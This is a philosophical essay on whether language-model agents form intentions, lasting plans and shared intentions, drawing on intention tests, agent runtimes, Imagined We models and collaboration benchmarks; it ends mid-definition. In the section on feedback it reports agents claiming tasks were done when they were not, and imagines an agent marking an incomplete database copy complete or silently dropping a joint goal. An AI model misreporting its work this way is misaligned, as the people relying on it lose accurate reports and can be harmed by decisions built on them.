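Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to test for intentions using an agent's behavior. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In their simplest example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

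Suppose growth is worth 10 to Alice, the effort of watering takes away 1, and watering also leaves a puddle she doesn't care about. Watering then gets her 9. If growth were guaranteed, she would get 10 by doing nothing and would stop watering, so she intends the growth. If only the puddle were guaranteed, she would get 0 by doing nothing and would still water, so she does not intend the puddle.

In the formal version, π is the policy the agent follows (its rule for what to do in each situation), π̂ is some alternative policy, U is utility and Y is a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y when

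E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed at the values π would have given it]

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. Without that last condition, "growth and a puddle" would pass as well, and the puddle would count as intended. The full definition also fixes the outcomes only in particular circumstances. This is to exclude luck, as when a recommendation program gains viewing time because the viewer has fallen asleep with the app running.

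A language model's utilities are hard to look up, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the tester fixes the outcome and checks whether the behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that would choose the best policy under any such intervention and would switch policies only when it gained by switching. They argue that GPT-4, the OpenAI model they tested, comes close enough to being such an agent for the test to be useful.

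When a user said they thought they were having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 gave advice about the aspirin. By the test, it had intended the user to get help. In another trial, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, then moved on to "banana". The test can therefore identify intended means as well as ends. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) builds benchmarks on the same definition and concludes that language models can have consistent intentions in this sense.

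In another trial, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have led the model to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In either case, the added sentence changed more than the outcome it was meant to fix, which makes the result unreliable. This problem will recur with language models, because the usual way to "guarantee" an outcome for them is to add words to the prompt.

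The test has a bigger limitation for lasting plans, because Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. Alice would pass the test with the watering can in her hand even if the idea had occurred to her only a second earlier. They say their definition covers commitment because choosing a policy commits the agent's later decisions. That seems too generous, since a policy is a rule about what to do in each situation, and an agent can follow one without storing anything on Monday about what to do on Tuesday. In the banana game, GPT-4 could work out each reply afresh from the instructions and the transcript.

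### Plans kept outside the network

Engineers get a language model to carry a decision from Monday to Tuesday by building a program around it. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes the model in such an agent as the kernel of a larger control loop that also includes tools, external memory, repeated planning and monitoring. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) has a more detailed account of how the work divides between the model and the surrounding program, known as the runtime:

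1. The runtime puts together a prompt containing the user's goal, descriptions of the available tools, and any stored notes and earlier results.
2. The model writes some reasoning and names an action.
3. The runtime interprets what the model wrote, runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. The cycle repeats until a stopping condition holds.

The runtime determines which tools exist, when to retry, when to stop and what to keep in memory. This information reaches the model only if the runtime writes it into the prompt. The paper uses "Cartesian", an allusion to Descartes's division of mind from body, only as a label for this split between model and runtime.

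The coding agent that has to move the shop's database can therefore write "copy the customer records on Tuesday night" in a plan file on Monday. Its network retains no trace of that decision, but on Tuesday the runtime loads the file into the prompt, and the model can read the decision there. Judged by Williams's five marks, an entry like this looks quite different from the "rabbit" feature.

| Mark | The "rabbit" feature | The Tuesday entry in the plan file |
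|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Pushes the model towards writing "rabbit" | Leads to the copy, if the runtime loads it and the model acts on it |
| Distance in time | Seven words | As long as the file exists |
| Abstraction | A single word | Anything a sentence can express, from "move the database" to one exact command |
| Commitment | Competes with "habit" and "grab it" | Names one night, but the model can rewrite or ignore it |
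| Role in planning | Shapes the words that lead up to it | Can prompt a search for disk space and rule out a network restart, if the model checks new steps against it |

External memory seems to keep an agent acting coherently, at least briefly. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), researchers gave agents persistent memory, fed their own output back to them and set them no task. All the agents fell into cycles of reflecting and planning, and their activity stayed coherent. However, the runs lasted only ten cycles, and without a task the agents had nothing in particular to abandon.

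The best-known argument that such agents have ordinary mental states is in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. *AI Wellbeing* discusses the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 around GPT-3.5, by now a very old model. Each inhabitant has text files recording what it has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. Every day the program picks out the important memories and has the model write a plan for the next day. The plan goes into memory and guides the agent, which can revise it when something comes up. One inhabitant started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions.

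Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call these systems "full-fledged planning agents", but most of their argument is about beliefs and desires. On some theories, having a belief or desire means being disposed to act in certain ways, or behaving in a way that makes sense if one has it. On others, it means having an internal representation with the right meaning and causal powers. They argue that a sentence in an agent's memory meets all these conditions, because it has a meaning, affects what the agent does, and can be used to predict the agent's behaviour. For example, it would be very hard to explain the party organiser's day without mentioning the party.

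The same reasoning applies to plans in a loose, everyday sense. A written schedule for tomorrow has a meaning and affects what the agent does tomorrow. But a sentence stating a desire passes those tests too, so they can't show that the agent has intentions as well as desires. To count as an intention, the schedule would also have to settle questions that the agent would otherwise keep considering, and rule out incompatible plans. Smallville's daily plans last through the day, which is some evidence of intention. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's description does not establish that an inhabitant needs any particular reason to change its plan, or that it would notice if it had promised to be in two places at noon.

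They also add a condition that could exclude language agents. Something has no beliefs or desires if everything it does is explained by someone else's thoughts about what it should do. This rules out marionettes, however lifelike, and characters in novels. One might object that a language model works out what the character in the files would do next, much as a novelist would. They would probably reply that the model isn't someone else, since they compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex. If so, the condition is more of a threat when a person dictates every step. If a programmer fills in a plan file line by line, it is her own to-do list. The agent has a better claim to the plan if she writes only "move the database by Friday" and it works out for itself that it should make a copy on Tuesday.

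### When the model can ignore the file

The model's freedom to ignore the Tuesday entry doesn't by itself disqualify the entry as an intention, because people often ignore their own intentions. Someone who intends to go running before work and then stays in bed still had the intention.

The important question is how much the entry affects what the agent does. Suppose a tester changes "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in the file overnight and touches nothing else. If the agent now prepares for Wednesday, the entry is guiding it. If it still copies the records on Tuesday, something else is. It also matters what the agent does after departing from the file. An agent that restarts the network on Tuesday night, notices the clash and reschedules the copy is treating the entry as something it has to reconcile with its other actions. An agent that leaves the old entry in place and never returns to it is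 treating the file only as a record.

There are reasons to expect that some written plans are only diaries, which don't guide what the agent does. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* reports that the reasoning models write next to their actions can be a plausible story made up afterwards, and that changing its content does not always change what the decision was based on. A written plan could also have no effect on the agent's decisions. Small changes to the format of a prompt or a stored memory can alter an agent's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. If the Tuesday entry guides the agent as a bullet point but not as a row in a table, its influence depends on something irrelevant to what was decided. An entry might also never reach the model. In Smallville, the model scores memories for importance and relevance, and a plan with a low score might not be retrieved on the day.

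A designer can make the file harder to ignore by having the runtime enforce part of it. For example, the runtime might refuse any command from the model that would switch off the old server before Friday. A functional account can count this block as part of the agent, because it concerns how the whole system is organised. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that a system's knowledge of its own states may arise in the system as a whole and not within a single model. But a block that the designer wrote in and the agent cannot lift is a restriction on the agent, not something it has decided. The block would express the agent's intention only if the agent had decided to set it and could remove it for a good enough reason. The filter and override in a BDI program work in much the same way.

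### Goal drift and goal-directedness

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given when nothing has happened to justify a change. An agent that works for hours has many chances to drift. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* gives a reason to expect this. Once a model trained on records of other people's work starts acting, its own mistakes put it in situations the records don't cover. It then makes further mistakes, and the errors compound. Training the model on the results of its own actions reduces the problem, but the model still depends on the runtime for much of the information it needs.

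This is a prediction about long runs, and drift is hard to measure. Counting abandoned plans is not enough, because an agent sometimes has good reason to abandon one. The tester also needs to know what the agent had learned by the time it changed course. Three agents might all stop copying the database on Tuesday. The first stops because the new server has failed, the second because the plan has dropped out of its prompt, and the third because an error message led it to start repairing something else. The second and third have drifted, and better memory would fix only the second.

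Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, study a related property, goal-directedness. They had an agent navigate a grid to a goal square and compared its moves with the best possible ones, varying the grid's size, the density of obstacles and the structure of the goal. The agent's performance depended on the task's difficulty, but held up when they transformed a grid in ways that left the difficulty unchanged. This is evidence that the agent was responding to the goal's location and not to the grid's superficial look. They also analyze the model's internal representations, because there is no established method for deciding what goals a system has.

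However, good scores on a grid are weak evidence of a lasting plan, since an agent that replanned its route before every move could do just as well. A tester could use a grid with two equally good routes to adapt the test with two copies of an agent, only one of which has chosen in advance. After the agent picks a route and writes it down, the tester could return it to the fork, once with its notes and once without, and see whether the notes make it more likely to pick the same route. The tester could then add a small shortcut to the other route to see how easily the agent reconsiders.

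A poor score is also ambiguous, because an agent that fails on a large grid may have lost the goal, or may have kept it and navigated badly. In the database example, a failed copy would be weak evidence about whether the agent still intended to make it. Better evidence would be whether the agent then tried again, looked for another way or moved on.

### Tomasello's thermostat

In *The Evolution of Agency*, Michael Tomasello, a psychologist at Duke University, describes agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the circumstances, and monitor whether their actions are effective. He distinguishes four types of agency in the line that led to us. The first vertebrates were goal-directed agents, the first mammals were intentional ones and the first apes were rational ones, while the first humans could also share agency with one another.

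In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that AI researchers could learn from this sequence. *Goal-Directed Agency*, an unsigned Orange Pill Wiki entry on the article, summarises his argument by comparing a language model to a thermostat. A thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. A language model responds to a prompt and stops, with no goal that it keeps checking the world against, so the thermostat is closer to being an agent. According to the entry, Tomasello allows that AI systems able to perceive and act in a virtual environment might qualify as agents one day.

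This is a good argument when applied to a bare language model. The couplet complicates it a little, since the model does write towards a chosen ending and reads its own words as it writes. But it cannot check whether anything beyond the text has turned out as intended.

The argument is much weaker against language agents. A coding agent can run the software's tests, read the errors, change the code and run the tests again until they pass. Like the thermostat, it has a target, a measurement, a comparison and a correction, so the systems that Tomasello's concession allows for already exist. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) uses this closed loop to define an agent, which must perceive, maintain a state, decide, act and adapt to feedback. By that definition, a single call to a model isn't an agent.

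A more limited objection remains. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that brains evolved to control behaviour and make predictions for that purpose, whereas developers first train a language model to predict text and then adapt it for control. A brain has many feedback loops that run at different speeds and continuously receive information about the body. In a language agent, all feedback has to pass through text, so the model can't respond to anything the designers didn't arrange to have reported. According to the paper, it remains unclear which features of brains are needed for the abilities that artificial agents lack, and the paper does not conclude that agents must become more like brains.

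A system can have feedback control, the first of Tomasello's four types of agency, without having plans in Bratman's sense. A thermostat, for example, adjusts the heating in response to the temperature, but it never chooses between incompatible options or prepares on Monday for something it will do on Friday.

For agents with recorded plans, feedback matters most when they decide that a plan is complete. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as done when the system's state showed otherwise. The agents could have checked, but nothing required them to. People make such checks out of habit, but designers have to build them into an agent, for example as tests or as an inspection of the system's state after each action. Some research agents have a separate monitor that detects when their reasoning no longer fits what they have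 retrieved and triggers a correction.

A false report of success is especially damaging to an intention, because an agent that believes it has succeeded has good reason to drop the intention. Suppose the coding agent marks the Tuesday copy as complete when only half the records have arrived. It will remove the copy from its plan, stop looking for ways to finish it, and on Friday switch off the only server that still has the missing records.

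## Intending that we act: how a system represents its partner's plans

Even if the coding agent does intend to copy the customer records on Tuesday night, that intention concerns only its own work. To share an intention with the programmer, the agent would need to intend that the two of them move the database, partly because she intends it too, and by plans that they can carry out together. An agent could finish every step on its own list on time without having such an intention.

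### More than doing one's part

*How To Share An Intention* (Velleman, 1997) describes two people lifting a heavy sofa. Each might decide only to lift his own end, hoping that the other will do the same. Both then have the goal of getting the sofa off the ground, but neither intends it in the strict sense, because neither has settled whether it will happen. A person who has lifted his end has done everything he intended to do, even if the other end stays on the floor. If he had intended that the two of them lift the sofa, he would still have a problem, and might go to see why the other end hasn't moved.

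*I intend that we J* (2020), a conference abstract, argues that someone can intend that we do something without intending to contribute to it. If that is right, "I intend that we move the database" does not mean the same as "I intend to do my part", and a tester could not find the first intention in a task list that contains only the agent's own steps.

In Ludwig's summary of the 2014 version of Bratman's account, the participants need certain beliefs as well as intentions. Put in terms of the database, the agent would have to represent four things:

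- The joint outcome, which is that the two of them get the database onto the new server. Her steps belong to this outcome, so if one of hers stalls, the agent's own plan has an unsolved problem in it.
- Her plan, as a plan. A forecast that the old server will still be running on Thursday is not enough. The agent has to represent that she is keeping it as a fallback, because this indicates what she would do if things changed. If the new server passed all its tests on Tuesday, she might let the old one go early.
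- Whether the two plans fit. The agent cannot find this out by inspecting either plan alone. Switching off the old server on Wednesday looks sensible until one compares it with her plan for a fallback.
- How the two intentions support each other. Each participant has to believe that they will succeed by way of both intentions if both last, and that each intention lasts only if the other does.

Suppose the agent notices the clash over the old server. Since it intends that the plans fit, it has to treat the clash as a fault in its own plan. It could move its switch-off to Friday, ask whether she can manage without the fallback, or find an arrangement that suits both plans, such as keeping a full copy of the old server on cheap storage. It can't go ahead on Wednesday and hope she won't notice, because its plan is supposed to work through her intention. Silently giving way isn't quite right either,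 because running two servers until Friday costs money. If she doesn't know how much, the agent has a reason to tell her before it postpones the switch-off.

### Whose decision it is

Someone who intends that we act seems to be deciding something that is not one person's to decide. *Two (Failed?) Objections to Bratman* traces one version of this worry to Searle, who pointed out that no football player can execute a pass play by himself, so no player can intend the whole play. Bratman replied with cases of ordinary individual action in which people intend more than their own actions. Velleman also accepts that one person can sometimes decide what "we" will do, as a boss can if the others will follow orders.

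Velleman's objection is about people who decide as equals, and it relies on a distinction between a goal, which leaves a question open, and an intention, which settles it. For example, a scholar with the goal of winning a research fellowship can also apply for a visiting professorship in the same year, knowing that she can't hold both, and let the institutions decide. Suppose instead that two people each intend that they lift the sofa. If the first person's intention settles whether they lift it, the matter is no longer up to the second person, so sharing an intention in this way would take "more discretion than there is to go around."

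Bratman replied by appealing to persistence interdependence. Each intention helps to keep the other in place, so one person can settle the matter without shutting the other out. Velleman conceded the point before his own paper appeared, saying in a footnote that Bratman had successfully refuted the objection. He kept only a milder complaint, that "we" intentions present the puzzle about shared discretion in a new form, though he granted that Bratman had shown how to solve it in that form.

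Bratman's reply requires the programmer's and the coding agent's intentions to depend on each other, but it does not require the two to have equal power. The programmer's ability to cancel the database move therefore does not by itself make the matter hers alone to settle, which would leave the agent with at most a goal. If the agent gave up, the programmer would presumably still intend to get the database moved, but she would no longer intend that she and this agent move it. So her intention about the two of them depends on the agent's. For the dependence to be mutual, the agent's plan also has to lapse when she drops hers.

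The agent also has to expect her intention to last. To meet Bratman's condition, it would have to plan Friday's switch-off on Monday because it expects her still to want the move on Friday, and be ready to change that plan if she changes her mind. An agent that waits for a new order before every step hasn't settled anything about what they will do. An agent that would carry on regardless of what she wanted also fails the condition, because it treats the decision as its own.

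### Beatrice and Baldric

Butterfill has tried to construct a case in which two people meet Bratman's conditions and still don't act together. In an early attempt, which he credits to Olle Blomberg, two bitter rivals are handcuffed to the steering wheel of a moving car, and each wants both of them to die. One plans to force the other at gunpoint to help drive over a cliff, but a jolt throws the gun out of reach. She then realises that she doesn't need it, because her rival intends the same thing. Butterfill used to think that if they then drove off the cliff, they would not be acting together, and that this refuted Bratman, but he is now unsure.

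Butterfill's second attempt starts with two people, Ayesha and Ahmed, who can each tilt a table along only one axis, so where a ball goes depends on both of them. Ayesha intends that the two of them make it hit a red square, while Ahmed intends that they make it hit a blue cross. Their plans are compatible, each relies on the other's intention, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Butterfill thinks they are clearly not acting together, because each treats the other's intention merely as an opportunity to exploit or a constraint to work around.

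Ayesha and Ahmed fail Bratman's first condition, so Butterfill adds a second pair, Beatrice and Baldric, who differ only in that both happen to have the red square as their target. Each relies on what the other intends, but neither makes use of the fact that they intend the same thing. Beatrice and Baldric meet Bratman's conditions. But Butterfill argues that if Ayesha and Ahmed have no shared intention, Beatrice and Baldric can hardly have one just because their targets happen to match, when neither makes use of the match.

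The argument is ingenious, but it depends heavily on sharing the intuition about the second pair. Butterfill tests the 1993 version of the conditions. Bratman later required that the intentions depend on each other, but this probably doesn't help him, because Ayesha needs Ahmed's tilting as much as Beatrice needs Baldric's. A defender of Bratman could instead accept that Beatrice and Baldric share an intention, though a rather cold one. The slides *Theoretical & Motor Aspects* reject Bratman's conditions as insufficient, and also list him among those who do not think every joint action is cooperative.

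In the lecture, Butterfill is "provisionally convinced" by the counterexample. But in *Three strategies for shared intention* (2025), he writes that after three decades nobody has published a successful counterexample to Bratman's theory.

If the counterexample works, a machine could have all five building blocks and still treat its partner as a useful mechanism that happens to have intentions. The coding agent might know that the programmer intends the move, rely on her steps and avoid interfering with them, without using the fact that they share an aim. A tester could look for this by changing the programmer's aim but not her steps. Suppose she decides to archive the data and close the shop, but everything she does before Friday stays the same. An agent that uses the fact that they share an aim would notice from her notes that they no longer do and raise it with her. An agent in Beatrice's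 position would carry on, because the steps it relies on haven't changed.

### Beliefs about beliefs, or one imagined group

There are two main ways to build a partner model for joint activity. One is to represent the partner's mind, including what the partner believes about the agent's mind. Suppose two hunters are chasing two prey and can catch either one only by working together. The first hunter needs to know which prey the second is after. But the second will choose partly by guessing which prey the first is after, so the first has to represent that guess too, and perhaps also which prey the second thinks she is expected to chase. If each of these three questions has two possible answers, there are eight combinations to consider, even before allowing for degrees of belief. A big advantage of this kind of model is that it can represent misunderstandings, but the agent may have to update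 every level of it after each glance or step.

The other way is to assume that the participants form a group with one goal and one plan, and to infer both. Its developers call this the "Imagined We". *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) starts from an ideal case in which a single central agent directs all the participants as if they were its limbs. No such agent exists, so each participant separately imagines one, works out what it probably intends, and does their own part. Since they all watch the same actions, their guesses tend to converge.

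The calculation is an ordinary application of Bayes' rule. Let g be the joint goal. Then

P(g | observed move) = P(observed move | g) × P(g) / P(observed move)

Suppose a hunter starts out thinking that "we" are equally likely to be after the left prey or the right one, with a probability of 0.5 each. Her partner then steps to the left. That step has a probability of 0.9 if they are after the left prey and 0.3 if they are after the right one, since he might be going around an obstacle. Multiplying each of these by the initial 0.5 gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the left prey and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the right. The two add up to 0.60, so the probability that they are after the left prey rises to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

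She then takes her own step in the joint plan for the left prey, which gives her partner evidence in turn. If he steps left again, with the same probabilities, her probability for that plan rises from 0.75 to 0.9. If he steps the other way instead, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, it falls to 0.3 and she probably switches prey. She never calculates what he thinks she thinks.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) applies the same idea to a person and a robot assistant. The model first draws a goal for the pair, then a joint plan given that goal, explicitly to avoid several levels of reasoning about each other's minds. The assistant infers what "we" want from both the pair's actions and the person's instructions. In the database example, the programmer would be likely to renew the old server's lease until Friday if "we" wanted a fallback, but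 unlikely to if "we" wanted above all to save money. After seeing the renewal, the agent would consider the fallback a more likely goal and move its own step.

The agent makes this repair without representing a disagreement. An Imagined We has one goal and one joint plan, so a clash between two people's plans can only appear as uncertainty about what the group wants. Suppose the finance department has told the agent to cut costs, but the programmer wants the fallback. They then have two aims to bargain over, and the model can represent only one. Bratman's condition that each party intends the plans to fit together presupposes that the agent can tell the programmer's plan from its own.

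On the other hand, the model avoids the trouble with Beatrice and Baldric because it doesn't contain two separate goals whose match the agent could fail to use. But the agent may infer a shared goal where there is none. An agent using this model while walking beside the stranger in Bratman's Fifth Avenue example would infer a joint destination, unless its designer had included the possibility that the stranger is just taking his own walk.

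Butterfill's 2025 paper describes a philosophical theory very close to this one. Several people take themselves, rightly or wrongly, to be parts of a larger agent, and all ascribe the same preferences to it. They use those preferences to rank combinations of their actions, and each does their part of a combination that ranks highest. The larger agent's preferences can differ from its members' own, so a group might act on a preference for pubs over wine bars even if everyone in it prefers wine bars. According to some theorists, intentions that people reach by this kind of reasoning make up a shared intention. If they are right, a machine built on the Imagined We might share intentions without having Bratman's building blocks. Bratman can allow for this because he claims only that his conditions are sufficient.

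The two approaches can also be combined. In the simulations of *Interactive inference* (2022), each agent has beliefs about the joint goal, such as whether to press a red or a blue button, and updates them by watching the other. It also chooses movements that make its own intention easy to read. When only one agent knows the goal, it will take a less efficient route to help the other work it out. To do this, it needs some model of what its partner can infer from its movements, which again requires at least one level of reasoning about the partner's mind, but also helps make the agents' intentions known to each other.

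### The hunting experiments

In *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Collective Hunting*, Gong, Tang and colleagues had people play a real-time hunting game. Nobody told the players which target to chase, but they cooperated well even when there were many possible targets.

*Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an "Imagined We"* (2025) compared human teams with two kinds of artificial team. In one, each agent inferred the intention of an imagined group. In the other, agents learned by reinforcement to maximise a shared reward. Humans and Imagined We agents performed consistently well regardless of the number and speed of the prey, because they settled on a single prey. The reward-sharing agents did not maintain their performance in the same way. Human observers also rated every member of the human and Imagined We teams as contributing a lot to the catch, including those far from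 the prey at the time.

The demonstrations that accompany *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting* show teams of three hunters chasing four prey. In an Imagined We team, the blue hunter at first inferred a different target from the red and green hunters, but all three eventually inferred the same target and the team made its catch. Three reward-sharing hunters each chased a different prey and caught nothing.

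People also played in mixed teams. Teams with Imagined We hunters performed about as well as all-human teams, and players found the teamwork similar. With each additional reward-sharing hunter, teams performed worse and players found the teamwork worse. In one demonstration, a reward-sharing hunter kept chasing its own prey until one of the two humans gave up on the target the humans had been chasing together, and all three ended up going separate ways.

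These results are good evidence that sharing a reward isn't enough to make agents pursue one goal together. The mixed teams are especially useful because the agents had to fit in with partners nobody had programmed. The results are weaker evidence about which representation is necessary. A much simpler rule, such as chasing whichever prey most hunters are already close to, would also keep a team on one target, and beating reward-sharing agents does not rule out that rule. Also, everyone in the game wants a catch and any prey will do, while the programmer and the coding agent have to agree on more than which server to move to.

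### What language models represent about a partner

A language model may learn something similar to either kind of partner model from text, without anyone programming it in. Researchers therefore have to find out what it represents by questioning it, watching it work with others, or examining its internals.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, put teams of language-model agents through four tasks taken from research on human teams:

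- In Shape Factory, agents make shapes and trade them to fill orders.
- In DayTrader, each agent chooses between a private investment and a group fund, which earns more overall and splits the returns equally.
- In Hidden Profile, three agents choose a candidate, and none of them has all the facts needed to identify the best one.
- In Map Task, a guide describes a route to a follower whose map shows only the landmarks.

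After every action, the program prompted each agent to describe how it saw the situation or the joint task, what its partners were trying to do, and what it planned to do itself. Chen and colleagues converted the answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and used these to score how similar the agents' answers were, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Task | Partner's intent | Task state | Own plan |
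|---|---|---|---|
| Map Task | 0.787 | 0.840 | 0.764 |
| Shape Factory | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.868 |
| Hidden Profile | 0.856 | 0.912 | 0.889 |
| DayTrader | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.902 |

In three of the four tasks, the agents were least aligned on their partners' intentions, although the margin in DayTrader was tiny. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents agree more easily about the observable situation than about what their partners are trying to do, especially when some information is private.

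That may well be true, but the scores don't measure whether anyone was right. In Map Task, the guide should answer that its partner is trying to draw a route, and the follower that its partner is trying to describe one, so their answers differ even when both are correct. A more informative test would compare what the guide thinks the follower is doing with what the follower says it plans to do. Chen and colleagues collected both kinds of answer, so researchers could make that comparison from the same records.

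High agreement is no better as a sign of a shared intention. As DayTrader groups grew, the agents' answers became more alike because the agents converged on investing privately to avoid being exploited. In one failed run, an agent noted that the others had explicitly confirmed that they were putting individual investments first, and took this as a reason to do the same. It represented its partners' intentions accurately but did not intend that the group succeed, so it used its model of them only to plan its own actions, much as a driver does with other drivers.

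How much a partner model matters also depends on what an agent can see. In Map Task, pairs running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drew routes with an accuracy of 0.52 when the guide could not watch the follower draw, and 0.98 when it could. Much of the guide's difficulty may have come from having to infer the follower's progress from messages. This suggests that designers can sometimes replace such an inference with a shared view of the work, though seeing a drawing is not the same as knowing what the partner intends to draw next.

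### Representing an intention and acting on it

A model might represent its partner's intention correctly and still fail to act on it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) looked for this gap inside six fairly small open models. Each received a message in which someone shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Only the opening words varied, indicating either that the sender was proud of it and wanted it recognised or that they wanted blunt criticism.

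Kwon trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity just before it replied which of these the sender wanted. The classifier got every case right in all six models, even for phrasings it had not seen in training. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. When the sender stated no preference and only mentioned, for instance, that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, accuracy was still between 0.87 and 0.95.

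In their replies, however, three of the models honoured a wish for recognition only 57 to 65 per cent of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Kwon then altered these models' activity as they wrote, adding a pattern closely tied to the represented intention, and the rate rose to between 85 and 98 per cent. The other three models honoured the wish 82 to 93 per cent of the time without this change, so the gap between representing an intention and acting on it is not a general feature of language models.

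In one model, the classifier could read the intention perfectly at layer 24, but adding the pattern there hardly changed the replies. Adding it at layer 28 made every reply follow the sender's wish. This fits the idea that a model first works out what the sender wants and only later, if at all, uses it to shape the reply. Kwon points out that many features can be read at earlier layers than those where adding them changes the replies, including features that models do use, so the order doesn't prove that the model had discarded anything. The added pattern was also rather unselective, since in two models it suppressed most of the criticism that other senders had explicitly requested.

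Wanting praise for a birdhouse concerns only the next reply, whereas the programmer's plan to keep a server running until Friday has steps, a purpose and several days to go. So Kwon's result does not establish that language models represent their partners' plans. But it does show that finding even a very clear representation is not enough, because in a functional account a partner model has to affect what the agent plans, and the classifier only detects that the information is there.

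The same question arises for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Researchers often test it with stories about characters who have false beliefs. *SimpleToM*, a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues that Kwon cites, found a gap between explicitly inferring such mental states and applying the inference. A model that scores well on the stories therefore may not use the skill with its own partner.

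CollabSim gives a more direct indication of what happens when agents interact. Chen and colleagues gave half of their agents instructions drawn from theories of human collaboration, including to keep track of what their teammates were thinking. In the standard version of DayTrader, this raised the cooperation rate for all four models, from 0 to 83 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. But in Hidden Profile with very short messages, similar instructions made two models go from always choosing the right candidate to never choosing it. Only three agents vote in each team, so a few votes could account for the change. Judging from the agents' logs, one possible cause is that some of them treated the theories as advice on being polite, and agreed early instead of drawing out what the others knew.

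Kwon found something similar on a smaller scale. Telling a model exactly what the sender wanted raised the rate of suitable replies from 65 to 93 per cent, while a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 per cent. The model apparently treated the vague instruction as permission to help. So theory-of-mind ability transfers unevenly to interaction, and prompting an agent to think harder about its partner can make the agent a worse partner.

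A designer could instead make the partner model a separate component. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied people playing a kitchen game in real time with a language-model agent built this way. The agent can send messages such as "I will make the next BeefBurger." A theory-of-mind module produces guesses about what the human will do, separately from the policy that chooses the agent's actions. A tester could therefore edit the module's guess, leave everything else alone, and see whether the agent changes its plan.

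A researcher can test a coding agent without such a module in two stages. On Tuesday, the researcher asks why the programmer wants the old server, and the agent answers that she is keeping it as a fallback until Friday. The researcher then says nothing more and watches whether the agent switches it off on Wednesday.

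## Programs designed to hold a plan jointly

The Imagined We hunters had to work out from one another's movements whether they shared a plan. In the 1990s, several AI researchers instead wrote down what each member of a team has to believe and intend for the team to have a plan, and some of them built programs to that specification.

### Two drivers and a corrupt backup

Levesque and colleagues begin with an example of two drivers. A knows the way to B's house and leads, and B follows until he recognises the road. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he has forgotten where B lives, he gives up the intention because he can no longer lead B home, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. B could also recognise the road and pull over to enjoy the scenery without considering what A will think.

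The arrangement can fail even if neither of these things happens, because each driver knows that either could. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and find another way home. If B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. B may even foresee this and be afraid to stop.

The programmer and the coding agent could get into the same trouble. Suppose they have agreed to load the new server from Monday night's backup. On Tuesday the agent finds that the backup is corrupt and that a fresh one can't be ready before Saturday, so the move can't happen by Friday. If the agent has only an individual persistent goal, it can now drop that goal, close the task and start on something else without telling the programmer. The programmer would then spend two more days preparing the shop's website for a server that will have no data on it.

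### The joint persistent goal

Treating the two partners as one agent and replacing "belief" with "mutual belief" in the individual definition doesn't solve the problem either. (Mutual belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge, but what the partners believe may be false.) The pair would then keep the goal until they mutually believed that it was achieved or impossible. But the agent has to give up the goal as soon as it finds the corrupt backup, since it can't pursue what it believes is impossible. The programmer hasn't heard about the backup, so the two don't yet mutually believe that the goal is impossible, and under the new definition they should both still have it.

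Levesque and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker from each partner in the meantime. Let x and y be the partners and φ the condition they want, here that the database is on the new server by Friday. ◇φ means that φ is true now or will be at some point, and MB(x, y, φ) means that x and y mutually believe φ. Then x has a *weak goal*, written WG(x, y, φ), in any one of these cases:

- ¬BEL(x, φ) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇φ): x does not believe that the database has arrived, and wants it to.
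- BEL(x, φ) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, φ)): x believes that it has arrived, and wants the two of them to believe this mutually.
- BEL(x, □¬φ) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬φ)): x believes that it never will, and wants them to believe *this* mutually.

The partners have a joint persistent goal, JPG(x, y, φ, q), where q is their reason for wanting φ, when three conditions hold together:

- MB(x, y, ¬φ): they mutually believe that the database is not there yet.
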